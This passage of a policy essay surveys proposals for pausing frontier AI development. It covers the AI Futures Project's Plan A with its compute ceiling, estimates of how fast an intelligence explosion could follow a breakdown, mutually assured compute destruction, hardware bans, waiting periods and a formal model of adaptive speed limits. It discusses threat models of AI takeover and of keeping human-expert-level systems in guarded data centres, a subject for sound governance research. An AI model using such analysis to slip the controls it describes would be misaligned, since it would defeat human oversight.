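The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to do the latter. It is a recommendation in the form of a scenario called Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and control the supply of new ones. They then let companies build stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.

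In the mid-2030s, AI development stops at systems roughly as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems control of a few critical functions, such as nuclear weapons, and resume development towards superintelligence.

The restart date isn't fixed. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told them that even a decade might not be enough to solve it, and that human researchers working without AI would probably need longer. As with the 2025 draft, the pause would end without an alignment solution mainly if it broke down.

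Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement breaks down, the race that follows could be faster than the one it stopped, because developers would have 10 to 100 times as much compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) estimates how much faster it could be. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

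These figures depend heavily on how strongly research speed responds to compute, although the explosion would still be dangerously fast in all the cases below. In Gan's scenario, a tenfold increase in compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, so the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and nearly four days in 2040. Even with the AI Futures Project's stronger response, an explosion in 2033 would take nearly eight weeks if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do now, instead of fivefold, as in the plan's early years.

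Methods also accumulate during the pause. Companies must publish their research, and the governments then decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try.

The harm from this depends on how dangerous the world would have been without the plan. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, speeding it up hardly matters. But if the risk was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a danger that did not exist before. This is one of the clearest cases in which a failed pause would leave the world worse off.

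The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its data centres where its rival could destroy them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose the compute they had added since it began, so any new race would start from roughly the level they had then.

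Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheater, because the country would lose its own data centres in return. The country would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot industry, or the cheater could soon rebuild. If the explosion took only a few days, hesitating for that long might be too long. These objections are strong, so it would probably be safer not to accumulate the compute in the first place.

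One way to do that is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments can easily allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that people depend on. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret programmes more easily than hardware does, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small models whose reasoning people can't read.

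A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and dismantle the chip industry, expecting that rebuilding it and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden programme with 100,000 chips would give its owner much more power in a world where nobody else had any. Another commenter objects that researchers might discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case limits on chips would not be enough.

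A limit on hardware growth looks like one of the most useful precautions for a pause of several years, since factories and data centres are easier to count than ideas. It would do less for a one-year pause, because fewer chips would accumulate.

### Waiting periods and speed limits

A waiting period slows development without a single date on which the limits end. Amodei suggests that for 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly stronger model, a company should not be allowed to use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period.

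Lifland estimates that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than the waiting period because each generation helps to build the next, so the delays add up. These are medians of wide distributions, based on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If it covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", companies could advance in many steps, each too small to count.

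Chips still accumulate under this rule, but only the newest models are held back from research. If the rule ended suddenly, the jump would depend on how much better those models were than the ones researchers had been using. Early in Gan's full-speed scenario, three months of progress makes research about 10 percent faster. Near the end, three months would make it about three times as fast, though a company under the rule would advance more slowly, so the gap would be smaller. The AI Futures Project's own version, a lag of about nine months, would hold back more models, but it has the advantage that the public would probably get new models before companies could use them for research.

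*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a more general argument for controlling the pace. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more from success.

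The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which is the highest level the technology may reach in each period. A company may stay below it, and the regulator adjusts later limits as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right adaptive limit gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the company preferences they consider. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later with a clearly better one. In this framework, a pause is a period in which the limit does not rise.

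The result supports using evidence to decide how to lift a pause, rather than setting a date in advance, but it has little bearing on jumps. The model lets a company that has stayed below the limit move up to it in a single period, and adds no extra danger for moving quickly. It also assumes that nobody can break the limit and leaves out rival countries. A regulator worried about fast catch-up would also have to limit how far each company could advance at a time and require it to test each new AI model before building the next.
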